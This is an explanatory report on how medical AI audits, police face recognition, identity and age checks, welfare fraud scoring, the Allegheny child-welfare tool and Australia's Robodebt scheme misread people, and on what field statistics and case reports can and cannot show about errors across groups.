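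A triage program that receives a reading of 94% has no sign that anything is wrong. More readings would not help if the device errs in the same direction each time, so even a long, complete patient record can be misleading. Developers could correct the error only with other information, such as blood tests.

The US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance in January 2025 that asks manufacturers to test oximeters on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. Its 2013 guidance asked for only ten people. The recommendations are not binding and mainly concern devices that manufacturers submit for clearance, so hospitals can keep using older oximeters.

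### Changing the patient's identity in a written case

Researchers test medical advice from language models by changing one detail about the patient, much as they test résumé screening. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes the largest such experiment. Nine models received 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background, and made more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes than for those with low or middle incomes.

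Later models did not necessarily improve. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-5 with 500 cases. For several LGBTQIA+ descriptions, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case. The older GPT-4o had recommended it in 41 to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*, a 2026 replication, tested OpenEvidence, a program used daily by tens of thousands of American doctors that bases its answers on medical literature. The test used 100 emergency cases with 20 descriptions of the patient. Advice on urgency, tests and treatment stayed consistent across these descriptions, but advice on mental health screening did not.

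| Description of the patient | Responses recommending mental health screening |
|---|---|
| No identity given | 9% |
| Transgender | 22–24% |
| Black transgender woman | 47% |
| Homeless | 78–87% |

Other tests found smaller or opposite effects. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, ten models gave 136,000 responses about patients with bowel complaints. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high when the patient was described as Black and homeless, enough to raise a rate of 10% to about 15%. Tessler, Omar and colleagues, in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs’ clinical decision-making for dizziness*, found fewer mental health referrals for homeless and Black transgender patients than for patients with no stated identity. The differences were mostly in ambiguous cases, which fits the signal model, where a person's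 group matters more when other evidence is weak.

As with résumés, these experiments measure a change in advice, which is not necessarily an error. Homeless people have higher rates of mental illness, so a doctor might reasonably ask them about it more often. Screening every patient with a given sexual orientation, whatever brought them to hospital, is much harder to justify. To count errors, researchers need to know what happened to real patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites one audit that used patient outcomes. The audit found harmful changes in priority when a case mentioned homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance.

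Young and Matthews also found no race effects in their tests on treating pain. They gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, six cases of acute pain and 50 cases written by clinicians. They varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them directly or suggesting them through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The choice of model mattered far more. Depending on the model and its settings, a white man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. Most of the models were smaller ones, and the study did not test homelessness or gender identity. Its estimates for opioids were also less precise than those for pain ratings.

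A model's answer can change for reasons that have little to do with identity. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the urgency of children's emergency cases on a five-level scale. They told the models to ignore social details, then added one such detail to each case. The rating changed in 16% of tests with a small general model, Qwen2.5-7B, and in 5% after the researchers trained it further on triage. But the added details included "White" and "stable permanent housing", and the researchers compared each rating with one for a case that had no added detail. Some of the ratings may therefore have changed only because any extra sentence can affect a borderline case.

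### Unusual symptoms and missing history

A patient's symptoms can matter more than their stated identity. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, on 60 cases in 16 versions each. In 52% of true emergencies, the tool's advice was not urgent enough. It recommended going to hospital for stroke and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), but for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing a doctor within one or two days.

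Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect in this test, although the test was too small to rule out an important effect. In borderline cases, the odds of a change in advice were almost 12 times as high when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and most changes were towards less urgent care. The researchers varied both the symptoms and the patient group, so the study could in principle show an overlap. Its main result is that the tool often failed on emergencies that were harder to recognise, whoever the patient was.

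The way someone writes about an illness can also affect the result. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical language models lose accuracy when patients describe an illness in their own words, even though the descriptions do not mention race or income. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), nine leading models all tended to recommend less intensive care when a medical note contained stigmatising language. A doctor's written suspicion, even if unfounded, could therefore affect a patient's care at the next hospital.

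Missing history is the least studied of these causes, despite evidence that scattered hospital records can distort risk scores. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that language models handled missing data in emergency triage better than older machine-learning methods did. They tested separately for bias by sex and race. A combined test would compare how much accuracy each group loses when data are missing, as Getzen and colleagues did for models that predict disease.

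### Doctors who use the software

Hospitals usually give a program's output to a doctor, who can reject it. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, tested how this arrangement affects errors. They asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Without help, the dermatologists were right 38% of the time and the primary-care doctors 19%. Both groups were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin.

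Suggestions from software raised the accuracy of both groups of doctors by more than a third of its starting level. Accuracy rose for both light and dark skin, but among primary-care doctors it rose more for light skin, so the gap widened. The researchers had chosen software that performed about equally well on both, so a test of the software alone would not have predicted this. Perhaps the primary-care doctors had seen fewer skin diseases on dark skin and were less able to recognise a correct suggestion.

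In Groh and colleagues' experiment, doctors judged photographs rather than treating patients. A randomised trial can show what happens to real patients, but only for the groups it records. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. The trial did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so it cannot show whether all ethnic groups benefited equally. Dense breast tissue can hide tumours on an X-ray, so a trial that recorded both breast density and ethnicity could show whether the women whose images are hardest to read belong disproportionately to one ethnic group.

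## Statistics from systems in use: police searches, identity checks and benefit screening

Police forces, websites and welfare offices mostly publish counts of what their software did, such as how many faces it scanned or how many claims it flagged. These counts cover the people the systems actually affect, but they omit much of what a laboratory would measure. Hospitals that run a trial, by contrast, can follow their patients and learn who was ill.

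### Why field figures differ from test figures

Real images are often worse than test images. Computer Weekly describes a review of Police Scotland's face searches, which found that the software could not search a sizeable portion of the force's custody photographs. The force blamed a fault that saved pictures below the recommended minimum size, and compression then degraded them further. These problems were unrelated to the faces of the people pictured. Most of those people probably benefit, because an unsearchable picture cannot produce a false match.

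Police also don't know the identity of everyone who passes a camera, so they can't check every result. If an officer stops someone after an alert, the person's documents may show that the software was wrong. If a wanted man walks past the camera and the software misses him, nobody learns of the mistake. Police statistics therefore include some false positives but almost no false negatives.

Some people encounter these systems far more often than others. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, the force concentrates its cameras in areas with higher crime. In the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), a Green Party member says the technology disproportionately affects Black and brown communities. Even if the software were equally accurate on every face, someone who passed a camera on the way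 to work each day would be more likely to be misidentified than someone who never passed one.

People who give up are the hardest to count. Suppose 1,000 people start an online identity check, 100 leave when the app keeps rejecting photographs of their passport, and the software refuses 50 of the other 900. The company can report a refusal rate of 5.6%, although 15% of the people who started did not get through. Many of those who left may have old phones or poor eyesight, but the company has little information about them.

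### Live face recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, parks camera vans in busy streets. Software compares each passing face with a watchlist that includes people wanted by the courts and sex offenders who must obey certain conditions. When a match scores above the threshold, the software alerts an officer, who compares the pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

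Between September 2024 and September 2025, the cameras scanned more than three million faces. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts were correct and led to 962 arrests. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten were Black.

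The Met gives its false alert rate as 0.0003%, which is ten false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. Almost none of the people scanned resembled anyone on the watchlist, so this rate would be tiny even for a mediocre system. An officer looking at an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong, which was about one in 208. South East Londoner reports that rate as 0.56% for 2025, compared with 87.5% in 2020. The 2020 figure probably comes from only eight alerts, seven of them false, so the improvement is real but its exact size means little.

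The overall rate also does not show how unevenly the errors were spread across groups. Calculating a rate for each group requires knowing how many of the scanned faces belonged to Black people. The table uses three possible shares, and the lowest is the Black share of London's population in the 2021 census. The last column gives the chance that at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people if every scanned face had the same risk of causing one.

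| Black share of faces scanned | Black faces scanned per false alert | Other faces scanned per false alert | Ratio of the two rates | Chance of eight or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 51,000 | 1,300,000 | 26 | 4 in a million |
| 30% | 113,000 | 1,050,000 | 9 | 1 in 630 |
| 50% | 188,000 | 750,000 | 4 | 1 in 18 |

The Met says the sample is very small and any imbalance is not statistically significant. On this simple comparison, the second claim would be true only if about half of the scanned faces belonged to Black people.

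But the comparison ignores the watchlist, whose make-up affects each group's risk just as a database's does. Suppose the crowd is 40% Black, 40% white and 20% Asian, and the watchlist is 60% Black, 30% white and 10% Asian. Suppose also that the software is equally likely to confuse two people in any group, but never confuses people from different groups. Black people would then account for 63% of false alerts, and in a year with ten false alerts, there would be about a 22% chance that at least eight were for Black people. The Met could be right that the software is not at fault, but most false alerts would still be for Black passers-by, because of whom the police were looking for and where they put the cameras.

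Ten false alerts are also too few to show that the software treats groups equally. Suppose half of all false alerts would involve Black people if the software were fair. At the usual 5% significance level, a statistician would suspect a problem only if at least nine of the ten did. If the software doubled the risk for Black people, that would happen in only about one year in ten. The Met relies partly on independent testing for its claim that the system performs consistently across groups, which is sensible because it would need many years of its own field data to show this.

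A later press release, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, reports 12 false alerts in a year from more than three million faces. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that a trial by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, with one false match and no arrests resulting directly from the technology. The trial's false alert rate was about as low as the Met's, but a low rate does little to show that a system is useful, since a camera that never raised an alert would have a rate of zero.

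### Searches of stored police images

Police more often use face recognition after a crime, to search a database of custody photographs for a face from security footage. When the National Physical Laboratory's test of this software came out in December 2025, the Home Office asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to examine how forces use the software. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026.

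CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, summarises findings on facial recognition searches by British police. Police made 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Officers sometimes relied on a possible match without enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

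The 74% figure probably counts searches in which the software returned any face, and it does not measure how often the software found the right person. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025) reports that about 2% of searches of stored images in Scotland in 2023–24 gave a positive match, which probably means that police accepted a returned face as the right person. The two figures also come from different forces and years. If the Scottish figure is at all typical, the great majority of the faces that the software returns belong to someone else, though many may be obviously wrong to an officer.

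An empty result is also hard to interpret. The other 26% of searches may have found no face above the threshold, or the picture may have been too poor for the software to use. Researchers studying hard-to-read people would want to separate these cases.

The inspectorate also found that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This finding matches the laboratory's results and may be largely based on them, since forces with incomplete records would struggle to count their own false matches by ethnicity. CaraComp says the bias is worse when image quality is poor, but NIST considers this unsettled.

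Missing records also weaken police leaders' reassurance about harm. In December 2025, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) said that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, although it added that this was "more by luck than design". If forces don't record which suspects came from a search, they are unlikely to have such evidence. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* has since described a man whose arrest, the force conceded, may have resulted from bias in the technology. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the data regulator found in August 2026 that forces complied less well with data protection rules in searches of stored images than in live use.

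Police can keep custody photographs of people who were arrested but never convicted. Every later search of this database can falsely match those people, a risk that people who have never been arrested do not face.

Some police forces use these searches much more than others. According to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, the Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 searches in 2023–24 and Police Scotland ran 3,813. That is about five times as many per resident in London as in Scotland. But the database is national, so a search in London can falsely match someone in Glasgow.

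### Identity checks online

Most people are more likely to encounter face recognition when they open a bank account or claim a benefit online. A typical service requires a photograph of an identity document, checks it for signs of forgery and reads the name and date of birth. It then requires a selfie, checks that a live person is holding the phone, and compares the face with the one on the document. Some services also look for the person's name, address and phone number in credit bureau and phone company records.

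The steps in an identity check fail for different reasons. A selfie may not match a ten-year-old licence photo, and someone who has just moved house may have a credit file that still shows their old address. Someone who uses a prepaid phone, or one in a relative's name, may have no phone record to match. If each of four steps wrongly fails 5% of people and the failures are unrelated, about 19% of people fail at least one step. If the same people fail all four, only 5% of people fail, but trying another method will not help them.

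Identity checks are therefore one of the few settings where researchers could measure both patterns at once. For each person, they could record demographic group, test the face comparison, and see how much credit and phone history the service finds.

The US General Services Administration, which runs the federal sign-in service Login.gov, commissioned a study of five commercial products that verify identity remotely. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (2024), by Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, tested them on 3,991 people. Two of the products performed evenly across age, gender, race and skin tone, and two others did not. One wrongly rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. Another performed better for Asian American and Pacific Islander participants than for other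 participants.

The researchers' standard for even performance was lenient. One product that met it wrongly rejected 10.5% of people, with a margin of 4.5 percentage points either way. Groups with rejection rates of 15% and 6% would both fall within that margin, although the first would be wrongly rejected two and a half times as often. Wrongly rejecting about one in ten people overall is also a serious problem for a service that people need to claim benefits, whatever the differences between groups.

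The study compared selfies with identity documents and sorted people by demographic group, but it did not compare participants with long and short credit or phone histories. So it does not show whether people with short histories failed more often, or whether they were the people the face comparison rejected. Participants also needed an identity document and a phone, which some of the people who are hardest to identify do not have.

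British figures from an older service suggest that poverty affects whether people can prove their identity online. GOV.UK Verify used private companies to confirm people's identities for government websites. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found in *Investigation into Verify* (2019) that 48% of people who tried to sign up succeeded, when the government had expected 90%. Among people claiming Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, only 38% succeeded. Thin credit files probably explain part of this difference, because the companies relied on credit records. But claimants may also have lacked passports or found the website difficult, and we can't tell from the two percentages how much each cause contributed.

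### Age estimates and missing documents

Websites and shops that sell adult products can estimate a customer's age from a photograph. In principle, this helps people with thin records because it requires no credit file, bank account or passport. But customers can have difficulty if the estimate is wrong and they have to prove their age another way.

NIST tests age-estimation software with a rule called Challenge 25, which resembles the policy of many shops that sell alcohol. To leave a safety margin, the software lets a customer through only if it estimates an age of at least 25, even where the legal age is 18. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) counts a false positive when the software estimates that someone aged 14 to 17 is over 25. A false negative occurs when someone is old enough but the software judges them too young. A higher challenge age stops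 more teenagers but also inconveniences more young adults.

NIST's May 2026 results show progress on both false positives and false negatives, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The German company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate, at 1.7%, with a margin of one percentage point either way. An algorithm from Onfido had a false negative rate of 6.0% for women, the lowest in NIST's tests so far, and 12.8% for men, the second lowest. Men, who are not a marginalised group, were still about twice as likely as women to be judged too young.

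Results also differ by region of birth. NIST measures the average size of the errors in years and marks averages above 3.5 as a cause for concern. Innovatrics, another developer, brought its average for East African men and women below that level in the same update. This average does not show whether the estimates are too high or too low. If software overestimates one group's ages by three years and underestimates another's by three years, the average error is the same for both, but only the second group will have trouble buying alcohol. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore also publish errors with their sign for each algorithm and group.

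Most adults who fail the estimate can show a driving licence or a passport. Other common methods use a credit card, a bank account or a mobile phone contract. Each requires a record that some adults lack. In a 2021 survey for Britain's Cabinet Office, about 2% of people had no photo identification, and they were more likely to be unemployed, severely disabled or without qualifications.

Suppose a website uses Onfido's algorithm with photo identification as the only alternative, and being misjudged is unrelated to lacking a document. Of every 1,000 men old enough to enter, 128 would fail the estimate, and about three of those would also have no document and so be excluded. An audit by sex would show that 0.26% of men and 0.12% of women were excluded. But the chance of exclusion is 12.8% for a man without identification and close to zero for a man with a passport. An audit that records only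 sex would miss this much wider gap between people with and without documents.

A few adults might fail a selfie age check every time. Someone with a growth disorder may look like a child in every photograph, so taking another selfie would not help. NIST also tests whether software estimates a person's age better when it has an earlier photograph taken at a known age. This could help someone with an unusual face, but only if such a photograph exists.

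NIST tests age estimation mainly on the kinds of official photos it uses in its face recognition tests. A website's customers mostly take selfies, sometimes in poor light, so its actual error rates may differ. The website may never learn these rates, because a 30-year-old who fails the age estimate and leaves looks the same in its statistics as a 15-year-old who does.

### Fraud scores for people on benefits

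Welfare offices hold detailed files on the people they pay, and several have used these files to choose whom to investigate for fraud. These files are rarely thin, so errors depend much more on what the agency has recorded and how the software interprets it than on the amount of data.

Rotterdam used an automated system to screen benefit recipients for possible fraud until 2021. For *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), reporters from the magazine WIRED and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its training data. The model learned from 12,707 earlier investigations and used 315 facts about each person, including their age, sex, language skills, relationships and housing. The reporters found that scores tended to be higher for women, young people, parents, people who did not speak Dutch fluently and people who struggled to find work. None of these facts is evidence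 of fraud, though some may be correlated with errors in claims.

Caseworkers' notes also affected the score, but for some of these notes the developers recorded only whether a comment existed, not what it said. A caseworker who praised a client's efforts to find work would therefore produce the same entry as one who complained about them.

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes a model that used 15 facts about each applicant and left out sex, age and nationality. The facts included earlier benefit claims, savings and the number of addresses on file. In tests, an early version wrongly flagged immigrants more often than other applicants. The city reweighted its training examples until that difference largely disappeared.

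The city then tried the model on real applications. This time, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding claims worth investigating. The city ended the project. The reversal shows why tests on old cases don't reliably predict how a system will perform in use. The new applicants differed from the people in the training data, and some groups may have been small enough for chance to affect the results. The reporters could describe these results because Amsterdam gave them access to its work, which few agencies have done.

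France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, has scored far more people. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code for versions of the scoring system used between 2010 and 2018, and published an analysis in 2023. A person's score rose if they had a low income, were unemployed, lived in a poor neighbourhood, spent a large share of their income on rent, or worked while receiving the allowance for disabled adults.

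The French model predicted overpayments, most of which come from mistakes rather than fraud. People whose benefits depend on their monthly earnings have to report more changes and can make more errors. The agency could therefore reasonably argue that a high score correctly predicts a mistake in the file. The harm comes when the agency treats that prediction as suspicion of fraud, or when repeated checks delay payments that a family needs for rent. Using overpayments as a proxy for fraud makes the score look more relevant than it is, as happened when the hospital program used costs to represent illness.

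The disabled worker is a closer example of someone with an atypical record. A system built on the assumption that people either work or receive a disability allowance may flag someone who legally does both. But the analysis examined what raised a score and did not compare error rates for common and rare combinations of circumstances. The evidence on all three systems shows which circumstances attracted attention or which groups had more errors, but not how unusual each person's whole record was.

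### Families with detailed public records

In child welfare screening, a long record can harm a family more than a sparse one. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a tool for screening hotline calls about possible child neglect. The tool uses public records about the household to score each call from 1 to 20, and a worker considers the score when deciding whether to investigate.

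Suppose two mothers suffer from depression and drink too much. One attends a county clinic and receives food assistance, so several public databases hold information about her. The other pays for private therapy and rehabilitation, so those databases hold nothing about her treatment. If a neighbour reports both families, the tool has far more signs of trouble for the first, and the lack of records makes the second family look safe.

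Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, made this argument in *Automating Inequality* (2018). She calculated that a quarter of the tool's predictors measured the use of programmes for poor people. In *The Devil is in the Details*, Gerchick and colleagues (2023) pointed to predictors that recorded whether a member of the household had ever been in the county's jail or behavioural health system. Such an entry never expires, so a parent who recovered from an addiction ten years ago cannot remove it. The study was a project of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation.

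The tool's defenders can point to evidence that its scores reflect real danger. Vaithianathan and colleagues (2020), in *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model for Screening Child Maltreatment Referrals*, found that children with high scores were more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. The tool's own target includes whether the authorities later removed a child from home. Hospital visits are better evidence than this target because they do not depend on the county's decision to investigate.

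The injury study does not refute Eubanks's objection, however, because high-scoring children can be in more danger on average even if the tool underestimates the danger to children whose parents pay for private care. To test this, researchers would have to obtain private treatment records for families at every income level and compare children whose parents have the same problems but different amounts of public data. The county does not hold those records.

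The authorities in Allegheny have watched poor families for years, so the tool doesn't lack data on them and may predict rather accurately what the authorities will do about them. The families with the thinnest public records are often better off. When the tool misses neglect in one of these households, the parents are spared an investigation, but the child goes without help.

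## Case reports and interviews with people who were misread

Court judgments, inquiries and interviews often record what happened to people after a system flagged or refused them, which official statistics rarely do. Some identify the payslip or photograph that would have exposed the mistake. One well-documented case can prove that a failure happens and show the steps that led to it, but it can't show how often the failure happens or which group suffers it most, because the public hears only about people who discovered the error and found someone to pursue their case.

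### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, used a fixed rule rather than a learned model. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on that fortnight's earnings. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the court judgment that approved the latest compensation, describes how the software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. Anyone who could not explain the difference received a debt.

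Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the next 13 while on benefits. The tax record shows A$26,000. The software divides this by 26 and assigns A$1,000 of income to each fortnight in which the person truthfully reported none. The size of the false debt depends on the benefit. The table assumes a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

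| Earnings over the year | Benefits correctly paid | Entitlement after averaging | False debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$2,000 for 13 fortnights, then nothing for 13 on benefits | A$6,500 | A$650 | A$5,850 |
| A$2,000 and nothing in alternate fortnights, on benefits all year | A$6,500 | A$1,300 | A$5,200 |
| A$1,000 every fortnight, on benefits all year | A$1,300 | A$1,300 | A$0 |

All three people have the same annual income, so the tax record cannot distinguish them. The agency already had fortnightly reports that could, but it treated the less precise annual figure as a reason to doubt those reports.

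Very few real recipients resembled the person in the last row. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government data for the royal commission that investigated the scheme, and summarised the results for Austaxpolicy. Among people with earnings, less than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year, compared with about 5% of those on unemployment benefit and 5 to 10% of those on parenting payments. More than 80% of the others had incomes at least A$200 above or below their own average in some fortnights. Their records were atypical in the sense that they broke an assumption built into the rule, but they were normal among benefit recipients with earnings.

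Deanna Amato's experience closely matches the first row. She worked full-time for the first half of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit. The software averaged her wages over the whole year. Her test case in 2019 led the government to admit that debts calculated this way were unlawful.

According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. That is an average of roughly A$4,100 claimed and A$2,000 recovered per person. The method was unlawful for everyone, but the size of the error varied, and some people did owe money. When officials later recalculated some debts from actual earnings, the new figure was sometimes as large as the amount they had already collected.

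The agency applied the average by default to people who did not answer its letter. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that some had never received the first letter. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that disability or distress prevented others from replying, and that the file markers meant to protect vulnerable people often lapsed. People who had no fixed address or had lost their old payslips were therefore probably among the least able to correct the record.

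In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the commission's description of the scheme as a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law required the use of actual fortnightly earnings. The proposal sent to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that agencies let independent experts examine the rules behind automated decisions and make contact easier for people who move around or lack technology.

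The government has since refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about A$112 million under a first settlement. The second, which Beach approved in June 2026, adds A$475 million. Most claimants can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their case, or ask for an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are expected to end in March 2027 and the individually assessed payments to start in mid-2028.

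SBS reports that about 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, compared with the 433,000 affected. Some may have decided the sum was not worth the trouble. But people had to receive a notice to register, so some of those who never received the original letter may have been missed.

Under Robodebt, the agency checked only people who had received benefits, so the harm fell mostly on people with low or irregular incomes. These totals don't show whether the errors were larger for women, migrants or any other demographic group.

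### Wrongful arrests after face matches

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reported over a dozen. The difference may reflect different counting methods as well as new cases. Most of the people arrested were Black.

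Neither figure is a rate. New York's police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it, so the known mistakes are few by comparison. But many mistakes may never become known, because a person released after one night may not learn that software was involved, or may be unable to afford a lawyer.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. If police wrongly arrested 50 people in each of two groups, and 20% of the cases became public in the first group but only 4% in the second, there would be ten known cases in the first and two in the second. The pattern in the real cases is consistent with the higher false positive rates that laboratories have measured for Black faces with many algorithms, but it could also arise from whom police search for, whose photographs they hold and which cases campaigners take up.

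Individual cases make it easier to separate the software's errors from the police's. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in custody for an assault he did not commit. Police had searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and the software proposed him as a possible match. The match was wrong, but the picture may have had too little detail for a correct one, and the attacker may not have been in the database. The police then erred by relying on a result from a picture that could not support a reliable identification, and by arresting him without other evidence.

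The error in Porcha Woodruff's case was even easier to catch. She was eight months pregnant when police detained her for 11 hours over a carjacking. The software had again identified the wrong person, but surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. An officer who compared the footage with Woodruff at her door could have stopped the arrest. A more accurate algorithm might have spared Woodruff, but it would probably have helped Gatlin less because of the picture in his case. Requiring independent evidence before an arrest would probably have helped both.

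Written limits on the use of face recognition do not always prevent mistaken arrests. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In his complaint, Osorio says the department's own policy allowed officers to use matches only as leads, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, ruling that the constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The court has not yet decided whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

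Lipps, a white woman from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail, longer than most of the others. US marshals arrested the 50-year-old at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She was accused of bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She lost her home because she could not pay her bills, and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reports her allegation that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest. False matches are less common on average for white faces, but that did not protect her once police accepted this one.

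Police sometimes trust a facial recognition match over a suspect's alibi. In 2023 a Florida man named Dillon told officers that he had been more than 300 miles away when someone tried to lure a child from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. They arrested him anyway, and he was later cleared. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) reports that he is suing several agencies. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) criticizes police in that area for treating possible matches as grounds for arrest instead of investigating further.

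### Rite Aid's shops

Shop staff have less time and training than detectives to check a match. Between 2012 and 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for people it suspected of shoplifting. The Federation of American Scientists reports that staff confronted customers or ordered them out because of false matches, and searched an 11-year-old girl.

According to the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 complaint against the company, a single stored picture produced more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. One shoplifter could not have visited them all. The picture behaved like what biometric specialists call a "lamb", because many other people's faces matched it. Those customers were misread because somebody else's picture was in the database, and they need not have had unusual faces or thin records themselves.

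Unlike most case reports, this one also compares places. The regulator found more false positives in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and Rite Aid had also installed the system disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods. The two effects multiply. In a made-up example, if a group's members are twice as likely to shop where there is a camera, and each visit there is three times as likely to cause a false alert, they face six times as many false alerts. Fixing the algorithm would remove the factor of three, but they would still face twice as many.

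Poor photographs and inadequate training also contributed. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said the system was a pilot in a limited number of shops, but it accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition in its shops. No court tested the evidence at trial.

### Refusals by identity checks

When an identity check wrongly refuses someone, that person usually knows that something went wrong but not which step failed. WIRED's *When Face Recognition Doesn't Know Your Face Is a Face* (2025) describes Autumn Gardiner, who has Freeman-Sheldon syndrome, a rare condition that affects the muscles of the face. When she went to a Connecticut licensing office to change her name after getting married, the system rejected one photograph of her after another. Another woman with a facial difference could not complete the selfie check for an online Social Security account.

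Better matching would not have helped Gardiner if the program rejected her photographs before comparing them with anything. WIRED's interviews show that identity checks refuse some people with facial differences, but not what share of them have trouble.

Pa Edrissa Manjang, who is Black, delivered food in Britain for Uber Eats, which required him to take selfies to prove that he was the account holder. In 2021 the company removed him from the app he needed for this work, citing repeated mismatches. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission helped pay for his discrimination claim, and Uber settled it in 2024. Uber denied that automated face checks were the reason he lost access. Because the case ended before a full hearing, no tribunal decided whether the software had failed, whether his race had made a failure more likely, or whether a reviewer had made the mistake.

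Even accurate software will eventually reject someone it checks often. Suppose it wrongly rejects one selfie in 500, and a courier takes five a day for 250 days a year. If the errors are independent, the courier has a 92% chance of being rejected at least once that year. A company that suspends people after a single rejection would suspend nearly all its couriers within a year. If it waits for several rejections in a row, it will suspend few people by chance, but it will still suspend those whom the software rejects every time.

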